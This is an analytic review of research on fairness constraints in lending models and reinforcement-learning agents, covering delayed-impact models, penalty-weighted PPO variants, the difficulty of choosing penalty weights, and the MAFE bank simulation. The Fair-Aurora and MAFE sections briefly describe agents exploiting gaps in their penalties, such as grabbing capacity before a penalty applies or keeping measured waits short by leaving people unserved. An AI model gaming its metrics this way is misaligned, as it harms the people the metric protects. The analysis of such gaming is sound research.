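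A fairness penalty moves the lender along the same curve. Liu and colleagues show that as the penalty weight rises from zero, the best policy moves from profit maximisation towards full parity. With the table's figures, a moderate weight might raise the admission rate from 20% to the group's best point at 40%. A heavy weight might push it past 86%, which could lower the group's scores even as the lender's measure of fairness improves.

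Liu and colleagues prove that the lender's profit is concave along the line of equal admission rates, and likewise for equal true positive rates. None of these lenders could therefore get stuck in a poor local optimum, because a policy that no small change improves is already the best one. When scores fall in this model, the cause is the lender's objective, so better training would not help.

Their own remedy is for the lender to maximise the protected group's score gain, subject to a limit on lost profit. In the table, this lender would approve 40 applicants. The first 20 loans would earn as much profit as ten repaid loans, and the second 20 would lose half of that. The method requires a trustworthy estimate of how a loan changes a borrower's score, and the study's figures of 75 and −150 were assumptions.

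### The same lender over many steps

One round of lending might be too short to judge by, since borrowers who repay can come back with better scores. In *Fairness is not static*, D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) extended the lending problem to many rounds with a simulator, ML-fairness-gym, which Srinivasan (2020) describes in *ML-fairness-gym*. As in Liu's model, repaid loans raise scores and defaults lower them, but here the same people may apply again. The bank works out its thresholds from the results of its past loans.

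The researchers compared two agents. One chose the thresholds that maximised immediate profit, and the other did the same while keeping true positive rates equal between the groups at every step. Neither planned ahead, so neither counted future profits when deciding whether to accept a loss now. The equal-opportunity agent sometimes used a lower threshold for group 2, which had started with lower scores. It over-lent to group 2, whose average score fell further than group 1's, and the gap between the groups ended up wider than under the profit-maximising agent. The delayed harm in Liu's model therefore persisted over many steps.

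But Group 2 also received many more loans from the equal-opportunity agent. Srinivasan leaves open which agent was better for the group, because that depends on whether one counts credit scores or loans. Someone who borrowed, bought a car and then defaulted has a lower score, but also had the use of the money. The simulator doesn't track what people do with their loans.

The second finding is that the agent equalised recall (the true positive rate) at each step, but recall over the whole simulation was unequal. Xu and colleagues' example shows the same discrepancy in approval rates. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It can arise in lending because loans change borrowers' scores, which changes the mix of applicants from one step to the next.

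### When refusal does the harm

Williams and Kolter (2019), in *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion: fairness constraints bring groups together, and it is the unconstrained lender that drives them apart. They describe each group by the spread of its members' repayment probabilities, using a Beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) with mean $\mu$. After each round of lending the mean becomes

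$$\mu_{t+1} = \beta\,p_+\,\mu_+ + \nu\,(1 - p_+),$$

where $p_+$ is the share of the group that the lender approves and $\mu_+$ is the average repayment probability of those people. The constant $\beta$, slightly below 1, stands for the damage that defaults do. The constant $\nu$ is the low level towards which refusal pulls the group.

In the main example, $\beta$ is 0.99 and $\nu$ is 0.2. If a lender approves 60% of a group, with an average repayment probability of 0.9, and refuses the other 40%, with an average of 0.5, the group's mean falls from 0.74 to 0.61. If the lender had approved everyone, the mean would have fallen only to 0.73. Most of the drop therefore comes from the refusals. The rationale for modelling refusal this way is that people without credit find it harder to start a business or move to a neighbourhood with better schools.

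The lender in this example earns 25% interest and loses the whole loan on a default, so it breaks even at a repayment probability of 80%. If it considers only the present round, it applies that threshold to everyone and the two groups converge. A lender that plans ahead, with a discount factor of 0.6, lends at a loss for a while to a group that will become profitable, but only if it can recover the money soon enough. Groups that start with a mean repayment probability of 0.76 or more rise to 0.976, and groups that start lower end at 0.617. Williams and Kolter call this a Matthew effect, after the saying that the rich get richer and the poor get poorer. A person in the poorer group then needs a higher repayment probability to get a loan than a person in the richer one.

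This complicates the argument for foresight based on the investment candidates, whom a patient lender approved and an impatient one rejected. Here too, patience leads the lender to invest in borrowers, but only in the group that is already close to profitable. The lender has found its best policy, but the poorer group remains stuck at a low equilibrium.

Demographic parity, equal opportunity and a single threshold all prevent the split, because in this model they never give the group with the lower mean the higher threshold. As long as thresholds stay above $\nu/\beta$, about 0.2, a lower threshold leads to a higher mean in the long run, so the poorer group catches up. From then on, the lender treats the two groups alike. Williams and Kolter prove this for any interest rate up to $\beta/\nu - 1$, a loose limit of 395% in the example.

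The model was also run on the TransUnion data for black and white borrowers. Without fairness constraints, the white group became much better off and the black group stagnated. Equal opportunity improved both. Demographic parity at first hurt the white group, but both groups ended better off than the white group had been at the start. A single threshold made the groups converge but left both worse off than any other policy did, so convergence alone is weak evidence that a policy is good.

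Williams and Kolter add that a fair policy leaves the lender in this simulation better off in the long run. A constraint can't raise the discounted profit of a lender that already maximises it, so the gain must come in later rounds, which the lender discounts. At a discount factor of 0.6, profit ten rounds away counts for 0.6% of its value.

### Why the two models disagree

The lenders in the two models can be identical. A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even at an 80% repayment rate, and so does one that charges 25% interest. The models differ mainly in how a loan or a refusal affects the applicant.

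| | One-step model (2018) | Equilibrium model (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of a refusal | None | Pulls the group's mean towards 0.2 |
| Repayment probability above which a loan helps the group | 67% | About 20% |
| Horizon | One round | Unlimited |
| Unconstrained lender | Maximises profit in this round | Maximises discounted future profit |
| Comparison | Scores before and after | Whether the groups converge |

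In the first model, a lender that lowers its threshold from 80% starts to do harm once the threshold falls below 67%. In the second model, harm starts only below 20%, and the limit on interest rates keeps an optimal lender from going that low, so over-lending, the only source of harm in the first model, can't occur.

The longer horizon probably matters less than the effect of refusal. D'Amour and colleagues simulated many steps of lending in which only loans changed applicants' scores, and still found a wider gap under equal opportunity. Changing the effect of refusal is enough to reverse the conclusion within one round. Liu and colleagues give a version of their formula in which refused applicants' scores change too. If a refusal lowered an applicant's score by 60 points on average, a loan would be at least as good as a refusal for anyone with at least a 40% chance of repaying, which includes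 all 100 applicants in the invented group above.

Neither study measured the effect of a refusal. For credit scores, assuming no effect is the more realistic choice, since a declined application lowers a score much less than a default does. That assumption is much less plausible for a family's wider prospects, which Williams and Kolter had in mind, though they don't claim that their model fits any particular data. Refusals can also stop people from applying. In *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues simulate applicants who give up after repeated unjust refusals or after seeing how their peers fare.

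Two more assumptions in the equilibrium model favor the constraints. The first is that both groups' distributions have the same shape parameter, which rules out the case in which equal opportunity gives the poorer group fewer loans. The second is that the lender knows everyone's repayment probability. Williams and Kolter relax the second assumption and find that the groups still converge if the lender is equally mistaken about both, but never converge, except in trivial cases, if the errors are unequal. Hardt, Price and Srebro found unequal errors in the TransUnion scores, which predict repayment best for white borrowers, so the convergence result is weakest for the kind of data to which Williams and Kolter applied it.

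Errors have a different effect in Liu's model. If the lender underestimates the protected group's scores, it lends the group too little under every rule, so a constraint that increases lending is more likely to help. The two results are compatible because a constraint can improve a group's position without ever closing the gap.

Later work explicitly describes how the effects of fairness constraints depend on such assumptions. VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms* quotes a NeurIPS 2020 paper that found the same constraint can have opposite effects in different settings. The constraint helps when the "leg-up" from approval outweighs a "lack of motivation", the weaker incentive to stay creditworthy when approval comes easily.

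Some researchers have since targeted long-term results directly instead of relying on short-term rules. Rateike, Valera and Forré (2024), in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, look for policies that lead to a fair equilibrium. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, built a classifier that keeps the probability of returning a solution with unfair delayed effects below a user-set limit. According to the survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), such methods estimate the delayed impact from later data, reweighted to represent the policy under consideration, and use the estimate as a reward signal.

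## Subtracting a disparity from profit: experiments with the penalty weight

The simplest way to give a lending agent a fairness goal is to multiply a disparity by a penalty weight and subtract the result from the agent's profit. The designer must choose where in training to subtract this penalty and how large to make the weight. *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) compared several places to subtract the penalty, and later papers use its agents as baselines.

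Their lending simulation builds on the one by D'Amour and colleagues. Applicants from two groups arrive one at a time with credit scores from 1 to 7, and group 2 starts with lower scores on average. The agent sees each applicant's score and group, then approves or rejects the application. Its reward is the change in the bank's cash. The disparity $\Delta_t$ is the gap between the groups' true positive rates, calculated from all decisions up to step $t$.

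### Reward, advantage or constraint

One agent, G-PPO (G for greedy), trains with PPO on profit alone. A second, R-PPO, has the penalty in its reward:

$$r'_t = r_t - \zeta\,\max(0,\ \Delta_t - \omega),$$

where $\zeta$ is the penalty weight and $\omega$ is a tolerance below which the gap costs nothing.

The third agent, A-PPO, keeps the plain profit reward and has the penalty in its advantage estimate. The advantage $\hat A(s_t, a_t)$ is an estimate of how much better an action is than what the policy does on average in the same state. PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative one less likely. A-PPO replaces the estimate with

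$$\hat A_\beta = \beta_0\,\hat A(s_t,a_t) + \beta_1 \min(0,\ \omega - \Delta_t) + \beta_2 \min(0,\ \Delta_t - \Delta_{t+1}),$$

where the last term applies only while the gap exceeds the tolerance. Yu and colleagues took the idea from control theory, where similar terms keep a system moving towards a stable region. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05 and the gap is 0.20. The second term is then −0.15$\beta_1$ whatever the agent decides. The third is −0.01$\beta_2$ if the decision widens the gap to 0.21, and zero if the gap shrinks or stays the same.

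A penalty that is the same for every action should not, on average, change the policy. If the agent approves with probability $q$, a constant $c$ added to both advantages contributes $q(1-q)c$ to the gradient through approvals and $-(1-q)qc$ through rejections, which cancel. Most of the penalty's effect on the policy in A-PPO should therefore come from the third term, which covers only one step ahead. The cancellation is exact for the plain policy gradient, but PPO reuses each batch several times and clips large changes, so the second term can still have some effect.

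The fourth agent uses constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which looks for the best small policy change that satisfies the fairness limit as a hard constraint. Yu and colleagues also included two agents that follow fixed rules instead of training by gradient. One maximises profit, and the other maximises profit subject to equal true positive rates.

| Agent | Where fairness enters | Lending result |
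|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | Nowhere | Less profit than every fairness-aware agent except CPO |
| Equal-opportunity rule | The approval thresholds | The smallest gap and a large profit |
| G-PPO | Nowhere | Less profit than every fairness-aware agent except CPO |
| R-PPO | The reward | More profit than G-PPO |
| A-PPO | The advantage estimate | More profit than the equal-opportunity rule, with a gap almost as small |
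| CPO | A hard constraint | One of the smallest gaps, but no profit |

CPO's result looks like the familiar poor policy of hardly lending at all, which meets any limit on the gap. CPO did better in a harder version of another simulation by Yu and colleagues, in which a monitor divides its attention between sites where incidents occur. There it roughly matched A-PPO, though it took two to three times as long to train as the PPO agents. In a third simulation, about vaccinating people in a social network, CPO again had one of the smallest gaps, but it also had the lowest reward.

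### Why the fair agents made more money

R-PPO and A-PPO both earned more than G-PPO, which was trained only for profit. Yu and colleagues noticed that profit rose roughly with the number of loans, and suggested that the agents that lend more take more risks for a higher reward.

This explanation is incomplete. Extra loans raise profit only if enough of the borrowers repay, and the penalty doesn't require extra loans, since an agent can also close the gap by lending less to the favoured group. G-PPO could have lent as much as the other agents did, and if lending more earns more, an agent trained on profit should have learned to do it. Either G-PPO got stuck at a poor policy that the fairness term helped the other agents get past, or it discounted later profits, which the comparison of total cash counts in full.

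Stalled training can't explain why the equal-opportunity rule earned more than the greedy rule, though, because neither of these fixed rules learns by gradient. One possible reason is that repaid loans raise credit scores in this simulation, so lending to more of group 2 produces better customers later. Another is that the equal-opportunity rule had access to the true repayment probabilities, which the PPO agents did not.

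Two further experiments would help to separate these explanations. The first would restart G-PPO from A-PPO's finished policy. If G-PPO kept lending at the higher rate, it had probably been stuck before. If it drifted back to fewer loans, then fewer loans scored better on its own objective. The second would reward the overall admission rate with no fairness term, to test whether rewarding lending volume is enough. Yu and colleagues ran neither experiment, so their result is at best suggestive evidence that a fairness penalty can lead a lender out of a poor policy.

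*Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* later tested A-PPO in the same type of lending simulation and also did not find the extra profit. Plain PPO, A-PPO and the equal-opportunity rule earned similar rewards. A-PPO, which was penalized for the gap in true positive rates, kept that gap below 0.1, while plain PPO's was much larger. But A-PPO had the largest difference of any agent between the two groups' credit scores, and that difference kept growing.

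Xu and colleagues retested the lending agents with rates calculated over the whole episode. Their own method, which estimates the gradient of those rates directly, reached a gap of 0.02. That was 87.5% below G-PPO's gap and more than 75% below R-PPO's and A-PPO's, which implies gaps of 0.16 for G-PPO and above 0.08 for the other two. The older penalties in R-PPO and A-PPO therefore removed at most half of G-PPO's disparity. Xu and colleagues say A-PPO is weak because it compares the current gap only with the gap one step later.

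R-PPO's penalty is based on past decisions, but an agent that maximises future reward also takes into account the penalties it expects later, so in principle it can plan ahead. In practice, reducing the disparity this way sometimes meant losing much of the reward. When Xu and colleagues simulated an epidemic, only R-PPO and their own method reached the smallest gap, 0.01, and R-PPO earned a much lower reward.

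### Penalising past and expected gaps

La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, penalise past and expected disparities separately. Their method, Fair-PPO, subtracts a multiple of

$$a\,\bigl|\bar G_1 - \bar G_0\bigr| + b\,\bigl|\bar V_1(s_t) - \bar V_0(s_t)\bigr|$$

from PPO's objective. $\bar G_1$ and $\bar G_0$ are the two groups' average total rewards in the last episode, so the first term looks backward. $\bar V_1$ and $\bar V_0$ are the average rewards that the agents' value estimates predict from the present state onwards, so the second term looks forward. La Malfa and colleagues added it because past rewards alone can be a poor guide, especially early in training or when outcomes are very random.

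Both terms have a weakness as training signals. The backward-looking gap is a fixed number once an episode ends, so it has no gradient unless the software ties it to the probabilities of the actions that produced it. An agent can reduce the forward-looking term by predicting equal rewards without making them equal.

The best-known result comes from a game in which agents grow and eat berries. Half the agents can move only every second turn, and the disparity is the difference in reward between these slow agents and the others. In a preprint, La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported that Fair-PPO cut this disparity by up to 50–60% compared with plain PPO.

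The cut in disparity is less impressive given how much reward both groups lost. In the fairest policy, fast agents lost 56% of their reward and slow agents lost 53%, so the slow agents' reward rose by only about 7% relative to the fast agents'. Halving every agent's reward would also halve the gap between the groups, without changing their relative positions. That is almost exactly what happened with both weights at 1, where each group lost 47%. Levelling down normally leaves the worse-off group where it was, but here that group lost about half its reward.

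Results were more encouraging in the same game with a different penalty, which compared a run in which every agent was slow with a run in which none was. With a forward-looking weight of 0.75 and no backward-looking term, rewards rose by 5% for fast agents and 18% for slow ones. The fairest policy under this penalty had a smaller disparity (0.25, against 0.41), but both groups lost around 40% of their reward.

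The 2026 version adds a simulated hospital, where three agents route patients, assign escorts and move doctors between wards. The disparity is the difference in outcomes between patients with and without impaired mobility. The other two methods in the table, FEN and SOTO, were designed to balance fairness and efficiency. FEN switches between an efficient policy and several fair ones, and SOTO trains one policy for the agent's own reward alongside another for everyone's welfare.

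| Method | Patients treated per day | Disparity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 105.9 | 6.83 |
| Fair-PPO, $a$ = 0.25, $b$ = 0.25 | 105.7 | 6.98 |
| Fair-PPO, $a$ = 0.25, $b$ = 0.5 | 105.8 | 6.62 |
| Fair-PPO, $a$ = 0.5, $b$ = 0.25 | 68.7 | 5.31 |
| FEN | 223.2 | 11.76 |
| SOTO | 240.0 | 9.10 |

At the lightest weights in the table, disparity was slightly worse than with no penalty. Doubling $a$ from there brought disparity 22% below plain PPO's, but the hospital treated 35% fewer patients than under plain PPO. All of these PPO policies performed poorly. Plain PPO sent only 6% of patients to the right ward and 56% to a wrong one, and SOTO treated more than twice as many people. The penalty made the hospital agents somewhat fairer, but they appear to have remained stuck in a poor policy.

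### What happens as the weight rises

In some experiments, raising the penalty weight reduces the disparity at the expense of profit. Valdrighi and colleagues varied the weight on the second term of an A-PPO-style penalty in a lending simulation where the lender sees repayment only from approved applicants. As the weight rose from 1 to 10, the disparity fell from 0.30 to 0.02. The agent met its fairness limit at weights of 5 and above. At 4, it narrowly missed the limit but earned more. The second term clearly affected the results, despite the cancellation in the plain policy gradient.

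In the attention-allocation task, Xu and colleagues found that larger weights reduced the disparity, but each increase in the weight reduced it by less than the one before, as one would expect from a squared penalty. Training also converged more slowly, because the ordinary reward made up a smaller part of the signal. The agents with larger weights nevertheless finished with higher rewards. This is better evidence that a fairness term can help an agent find a good policy than the lending result is, though the difference in rewards was small and the task did not involve loans.

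In other cases, fairness improves up to a point and then falls sharply. *Fair-Aurora* (2026) describes an agent that controls how fast a computer sends data over a shared network link and is penalised for taking more than its share. As the penalty weight rose from 0.5 to 2, a fairness index improved from 0.806 to 0.876, but at a weight of 5 it fell to 0.638. The suggested explanation is that the heavily penalised agent may have learned to take capacity during the first 50 steps of each test, when it had the link to itself and incurred no penalty, and to hold on to it afterwards. A lender with a penalty that starts late would have a similar incentive to favour its preferred group early.

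The most abrupt failure in lending comes from a prediction model trained without reinforcement learning. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) reports using 25 splits of the data to try to choose a penalty weight for a model that predicts loan defaults. Small increases in the weight often made the model predict that everyone would default or that nobody would. Changing the penalty from a squared gap to an absolute one did not help. The remaining gap also varied widely between the data used to choose the weight and the data used to test it. The researchers gave up on finding a moderate weight for the loan data and kept only a model with a weight of 1,000.

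A heavy enough penalty on the gap between groups favors a model that gives everyone the same prediction, because that model has no gap. A lending agent can likewise eliminate the gap by approving everyone or approving nobody. If the average loan loses money, approving nobody costs less.

### Why one fixed weight is hard to choose

Profit and disparity have different units. The lender from the first section gave up 640 dollars to close a gap of 20 points, so an absolute penalty closed the gap only at a weight above 3,200. If the same lender had 2,000 applicants instead of 200, its profits and losses would be ten times as large but the gap would still be 20 points, so the weight would have to exceed 32,000. If profit were also measured in cents, the weight would have to exceed 3.2 million.

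The size of the penalty also depends on the formula for the disparity. Two equally large groups with admission rates of 60% and 40% have a gap of 0.2, a squared gap of 0.04 and a variance of 0.01 around their average. With a weight of 100, the penalties are $20, $4 and $1. None of these would have much effect if the lender's profit were several thousand dollars a round, and a designer might wrongly conclude that fairness penalties don't work.

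Yu and colleagues' settings show how little a weight carries over from one task to another. R-PPO's penalty weight was 2 for lending, 10 for attention allocation and 0.1 for vaccination. They put the penalty in A-PPO's advantage estimate partly to avoid arbitrary weights in the reward, but A-PPO still needed its own weights. In lending, profit had a weight of 1 and the two fairness terms had 0.5 each; in attention allocation, the ordinary reward had a weight of 0.05 and the fairness terms had 0.32 and 0.63.

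The lending and vaccination experiments first rescaled each of A-PPO's terms by its smallest and largest values. This removes the differences in units but makes the penalty depend on the spread of the data. One extreme value shrinks all the others. When every gap is tiny, rescaling stretches small differences to the full range, so the agent may keep giving up profit to remove disparities that no longer matter.

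Small groups add noise. Suppose the lender has 160 applicants from group A and 40 from group B in each round, and approves half of each group on average. Chance alone produces an average gap of about 7 points between the observed admission rates. At 3,200 dollars per unit of gap, that costs about 226 dollars a round, a quarter of the original lender's 900-dollar profit, though the lender treats the groups identically. The expected squared gap shows where this pushes the agent:

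$$\mathbb{E}[\text{observed gap}^2] = (q_A - q_B)^2 + \frac{q_A(1-q_A)}{n_A} + \frac{q_B(1-q_B)}{n_B},$$

where $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the probabilities of approval and $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of applicants. The first part is the real disparity and the rest is noise. The noise is largest at an approval rate of 50% and disappears at 0% and 100%. A penalty on observed gaps therefore gives the agent a reason to approve everyone or nobody even when there is no real disparity left to remove. With 100 times as many applicants, the average gap from chance would be only 0.7 points. A tolerance such as $\omega$ also helps, but only if it is larger than the noise.

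True positive rates are noisier still, because only applicants who would repay count towards them. Each approval also moves these rates less as an episode goes on. After a group has had ten applicants who would repay, approving one more can move its rate by up to about ten points. After a thousand, it moves the rate by at most 0.1 points. The profit on a loan stays the same throughout, so a weight that suits the middle of an episode is too heavy at the start and too light at the end.

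The penalty's gradient matters as well as its size. A squared penalty hardly pushes the agent once the gap is small, and no penalty on the gap pushes an agent to resume lending after it has stopped. A heavy penalty, however, makes the profit signal too weak to learn from. Many PPO programs rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size. If the penalty varies 100 times as much as profit does, profit makes up about 1% of the signal after rescaling, and the agent learns very little about who repays. Making the weight ten times heavier then adds almost no pressure towards fairness but cuts profit's share to about 0.1%.

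Some compromises are out of reach at any weight. Suppose the original lender could also choose a policy that halves the gap to 10 points and earns 520 dollars:

| Policy | Profit | Gap | Best with an absolute penalty | Best with a squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 900 | 0.20 | Weight below 3,200 | Weight below about 12,700 |
| Compromise | 520 | 0.10 | Never | Weight from about 12,700 to 26,000 |
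| Equal rates | 260 | 0 | Weight above 3,200 | Weight above 26,000 |

The compromise is on the trade-off frontier, since no other policy has both a higher profit and a smaller gap. But as the weight on an absolute penalty rises, the optimal policy switches straight from the original one to equal rates. A designer who tried many weights would see no effect and then a sudden change, and might blame unstable training when the cause is the formula. With a squared penalty, the compromise is optimal for a range of weights, but someone who tried 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 would miss that range.

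### Weights that change

One alternative is to let the weight grow during an episode. Yin, Raab and colleagues, in *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics* (2023), trained an agent called R-TD3 to minimise

$$\sum_{\tau=1}^{H}\left[\left(1 - \frac{\tau}{H}\right) L_\tau + \frac{\tau}{H}\, D_\tau\right],$$

where $L_\tau$ is the loss from its decisions at step $\tau$, $D_\tau$ is the disparity and $H$ is the length of the episode. With 150 steps, disparity has 10% of the weight at step 15, half at step 75 and all of it at the end. The idea is that an agent which has to be fair immediately may steer the population into a worse state, while one with time to spare can first help both groups become qualified.

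Yin and colleagues tested this on a simulated population, based partly on US income data, in which people change their behaviour in response to the classifier. R-TD3 accumulated less disparity but more loss than the same algorithm with no fairness term, and it moved the two groups' qualification rates closer together. A short-sighted classifier that gave loss and disparity equal weight at every step had violations of demographic parity that grew over time.

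These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the growing weight, because the first baseline has no fairness term and the second doesn't plan ahead. The natural control would have been an agent that plans ahead with a constant weight. The schedule also behaves oddly at the last step, where the loss has zero weight and rejecting everyone earns the same reward as any other policy with equal admission rates. The agent also needs the current step as an input, since the same decision earns a different reward early and late.

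Another algorithm in the same paper, L-UCBFair, treats the weight as a Lagrange multiplier and adjusts it after each episode. Yin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the total excess disparity grows no faster than the square root of the number of episodes, so quadrupling the number of episodes halves the bound on the average excess. The proof assumes that rewards and changes in the population are linear functions of known features, which they say is often untrue in real settings.

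Even with a learned weight, the designer has choices to make. L-UCBFair requires a target level of fairness, a step size for the adjustments and an upper limit on the weight. The limit can matter a great deal, because a weight that stays there is in effect a fixed weight set by the designer. In *Simulating Eutopia* (2026), most of the self-adjusting weights settled at the highest or lowest value allowed.

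## The MAFE loan simulation: profit, disparities, admission rate and default rate in one reward

The bank in *MAFE*, unlike the lenders in the previous section, earned a reward for approving more applicants overall. Zachary Lazri, Min Wu and colleagues at the University of Maryland and J.P. Morgan first published the work in February 2025, revised it a year later and presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. The name stands for "multi-agent fair environments", which are simulated institutions where several agents make decisions at different stages. The paper also simulates a health system and a university whose graduates go on to work for an employer. Lazri's dissertation, *Analyzing and Enhancing Algorithmic Fairness in Social Systems and Data-Restricted Applications*, presents these simulations after two parts on one-off decisions.

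In each simulation, Lazri and colleagues trained agents on profit alone, on profit with fairness penalties, and on profit with both fairness penalties and rate rewards. Yu and colleagues left open whether rewarding lending volume could help a lender escape a poor policy, and this comparison comes closer to answering that question.

### The loan pipeline

Three agents represent three departments of the bank. At each step, a sample of people applies for loans. The admissions agent sets one threshold for everyone or one for each group, and approves applicants whose qualification score, between 0 and 1, reaches it. Approved applicants wait for their money because the bank's staff can pay out only a fixed number of loans per step. The disbursement agent decides the order of this queue. Once borrowers start repaying, the debt management agent can reduce their instalments by a percentage, either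 for everyone or by group.

Borrowers return to the pool after they repay or default and can apply again, as can rejected applicants. An episode lasts 400 steps but ends early if the bank has lost more money than it has received.

The borrowers come from the records of Lending Club, a company that matched borrowers with individual investors, and their loans range from 1,000 to 40,000 dollars. A logistic regression on these records produces the qualification score. Each person also belongs to an advantaged or a disadvantaged group, which could stand for race or sex, and the agents can see each person's group. Lazri and colleagues resampled the data to widen the difference between the groups' scores. The initial disparity is therefore a design choice, so the results don't estimate the disparity at any real lender.

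### How borrowers repay, default and get relief

At every step, the bank calculates the instalment $Y_t$ that would pay off the remaining balance by the end of the loan. The borrower pays

$$X_t = \mathrm{clip}(p_t + \varepsilon_t,\ 0,\ 1)\; Y_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the borrower's propensity to pay and $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.025. "Clip" keeps the paid share between 0 and 1. A linear regression predicts the propensity from the Lending Club data. Its training target is 1 for people who never defaulted, and for the others it is the fraction of the loan's term that passed before the loan ended.

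A borrower defaults after falling more than 10% behind for at least two steps in a row. Because the noise is so small, a small drop in propensity leads to much earlier default. If the rule applies to each payment separately, a borrower with a propensity of 0.95 makes about 2,000 payments on average before defaulting, compared with six at 0.90 and two at 0.85. People who default quickly return to the pool quickly, so one weak borrower could default on several loans while a good borrower is still repaying one. Lending to weak applicants without relief is therefore very costly for this bank.

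A little relief makes a large difference. The published payment formula doesn't show how relief enters, but it can't simply reduce the instalment $Y_t$. Borrowers would then pay the same share of a smaller instalment and be just as far behind in percentage terms, yet 20% relief clearly raised the population's qualification scores in a test with five random seeds. If borrowers instead keep paying the same amount while the bank asks for less, 12% relief lowers the propensity at which people start to default from 0.90 to 0.9 × 0.88, or about 0.79, and 18% relief lowers it to about 0.74.

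Relief may also cost the bank little, because the unpaid part stays in the balance and later instalments rise to cover it. Suppose an interest-free loan of 1,000 dollars is repaid in ten instalments, with 12% relief on each. The borrower first pays 88 dollars instead of 100, and the payments rise to 122 dollars by the last instalment, which leaves only 17 dollars unpaid. With 18% relief, 29 dollars remain. On this reading, relief mostly postpones payment, and on a loan with interest the bank would earn extra interest on the postponed part.

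Each repaid loan adds 100 points to the borrower's credit score and each default subtracts 100, so a loan raises the expected score when the chance of repayment is above one half, compared with two thirds in Liu and colleagues' model. The rule has no upper limit, so unless the software adds one, two repaid loans would take someone from 700 to 900, above the real maximum of 850. These assumptions favour generous lending, because a bank that admits weak borrowers and helps them repay ends up with customers who have much higher credit scores.

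### Six terms in one objective

All three agents share one objective, with three rewards and three fairness penalties:

$$J = \alpha_1 \frac{P}{89{,}000} + \alpha_2\, m - \alpha_3\, d - \beta_1\,|m_A - m_B| - \beta_2\, \frac{|T_A - T_B|}{T_A + T_B} - \beta_3\,|d_A - d_B|.$$

$P$ is the bank's total profit, which is what borrowers pay minus what the bank owes the depositors who fund the loans. $m$ is the overall admission rate and $d$ is the overall default rate. Subscripts mark the two groups' rates, and all the rates cover the whole episode. $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the groups' average waits for the money.

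Lazri and colleagues divide profit and waiting times to put them on roughly the same scale as the rates. They list the divisors for their sweep of different weights. The three-way comparison weighted every term equally and presumably used the same divisors, since otherwise a profit in the tens of thousands would have far outweighed rates between 0 and 1.

With equal weights, raising the overall admission rate by one percentage point adds as much to the reward as 890 dollars of profit. Raising it from 50% to 100% adds as much as 44,500 dollars of profit, which is half of the amount that counts as 1 on the profit scale.

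The waiting-time penalty depends on the ratio of the two waits. Average waits of one and two steps produce a penalty of one third, and so do waits of ten and twenty steps. With equal weights, the bank should be willing to give up almost 30,000 dollars to remove a one-step difference.

The admission rate counts approvals rather than payouts, so if 50 people are approved at a step when the bank can pay only 30, all 50 count as admitted. The average wait includes only people who have received their money. A disbursement agent could therefore keep the measured waits short and equal by leaving the same people at the back of the queue for the whole episode.

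The pipeline also penalises selective lending, because approved borrowers leave the applicant pool while they wait for a loan or repay it. Suppose half the population are good borrowers, the bank approves only them, and each spends three quarters of the time out of the pool. The pool then contains one good applicant for every four weak ones, so the bank's admission rate is 20%, even though half the population would qualify. A bank that wants a high admission rate therefore has to lower its standards further than the population's mix of borrowers would suggest.

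### Training by keeping the best fifth

Lazri and colleagues trained the bank with a version of the cross-entropy method, which searches for good policies without calculating a gradient. According to *Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning* (2020), the method began as a way of estimating the probabilities of rare events. *Follow the Winners* (2026) contains a general statement of it, in which the program draws candidates from a probability distribution, scores them, and refits the distribution to the best ones. In the Fair Multi-Agent Cross-Entropy Method (F-MACEM), each round of training, or epoch, has four steps:

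1. Draw 100 sets of parameters for the agents' neural networks. Each parameter has its own normal distribution.
2. Run a full episode with each set and calculate the objective at the end.
3. Keep the 20 sets with the highest scores.
4. Refit each parameter's distribution to those 20 sets.

For parameter $j$, the refit is

$$\mu_j = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} \theta_{ij}, \qquad \sigma_j^2 = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} (\theta_{ij} - \mu_j)^2,$$

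where $\theta_{ij}$ is the value of that parameter in the $i$-th of the 20 sets. After 40 epochs, the final means $\mu_j$ become the agents' policy. Each network has only two layers, but training takes two to three days because the simulation is slow. A step takes 0.13 seconds, so an episode takes 52 seconds, and there are 4,000 episodes.

F-MACEM suits this objective because it needs only one score per episode. It therefore avoids the quotient rule, which Xu and colleagues had to use to get a gradient for whole-episode rates. It also draws and scores the parameters of all three agents together. In Garrido-Merchán's terms, this is a central planner choosing a joint action rather than three players learning independently.

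Some of the traps in earlier sections are less dangerous for the cross-entropy method. The lender with investment candidates lost money at any approval probability between zero and about 0.74, which trapped a gradient method that started near zero. The cross-entropy method can jump past this range if some of its samples have an approval probability above 0.74 and therefore rank among the best.

But the search can stop early because its samples become too similar. Suppose the score rises steadily with one parameter and has no random noise. Each round, keeping the top fifth of samples raises the mean by 1.40 standard deviations and shrinks the standard deviation to 47% of what it was. The next two moves are 0.65 and 0.31 of the starting standard deviation, and the search stops after moving about 2.6 starting standard deviations in total, even if the score continues to rise beyond that point.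 With many parameters and noisy scores, the spread shrinks more slowly, but the starting spread still matters.

*The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) demonstrates this failure in a small problem whose best policy is known. The plain method's spread collapsed, and it settled on a poor policy. When the researchers added a constant amount of variance in every round, the method reached the best policy from all three starting points. The published F-MACEM algorithm doesn't add variance this way. If the bank's training levels off, the objective may have a real local optimum there, or the search's spread may have collapsed.

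### Three rewards compared

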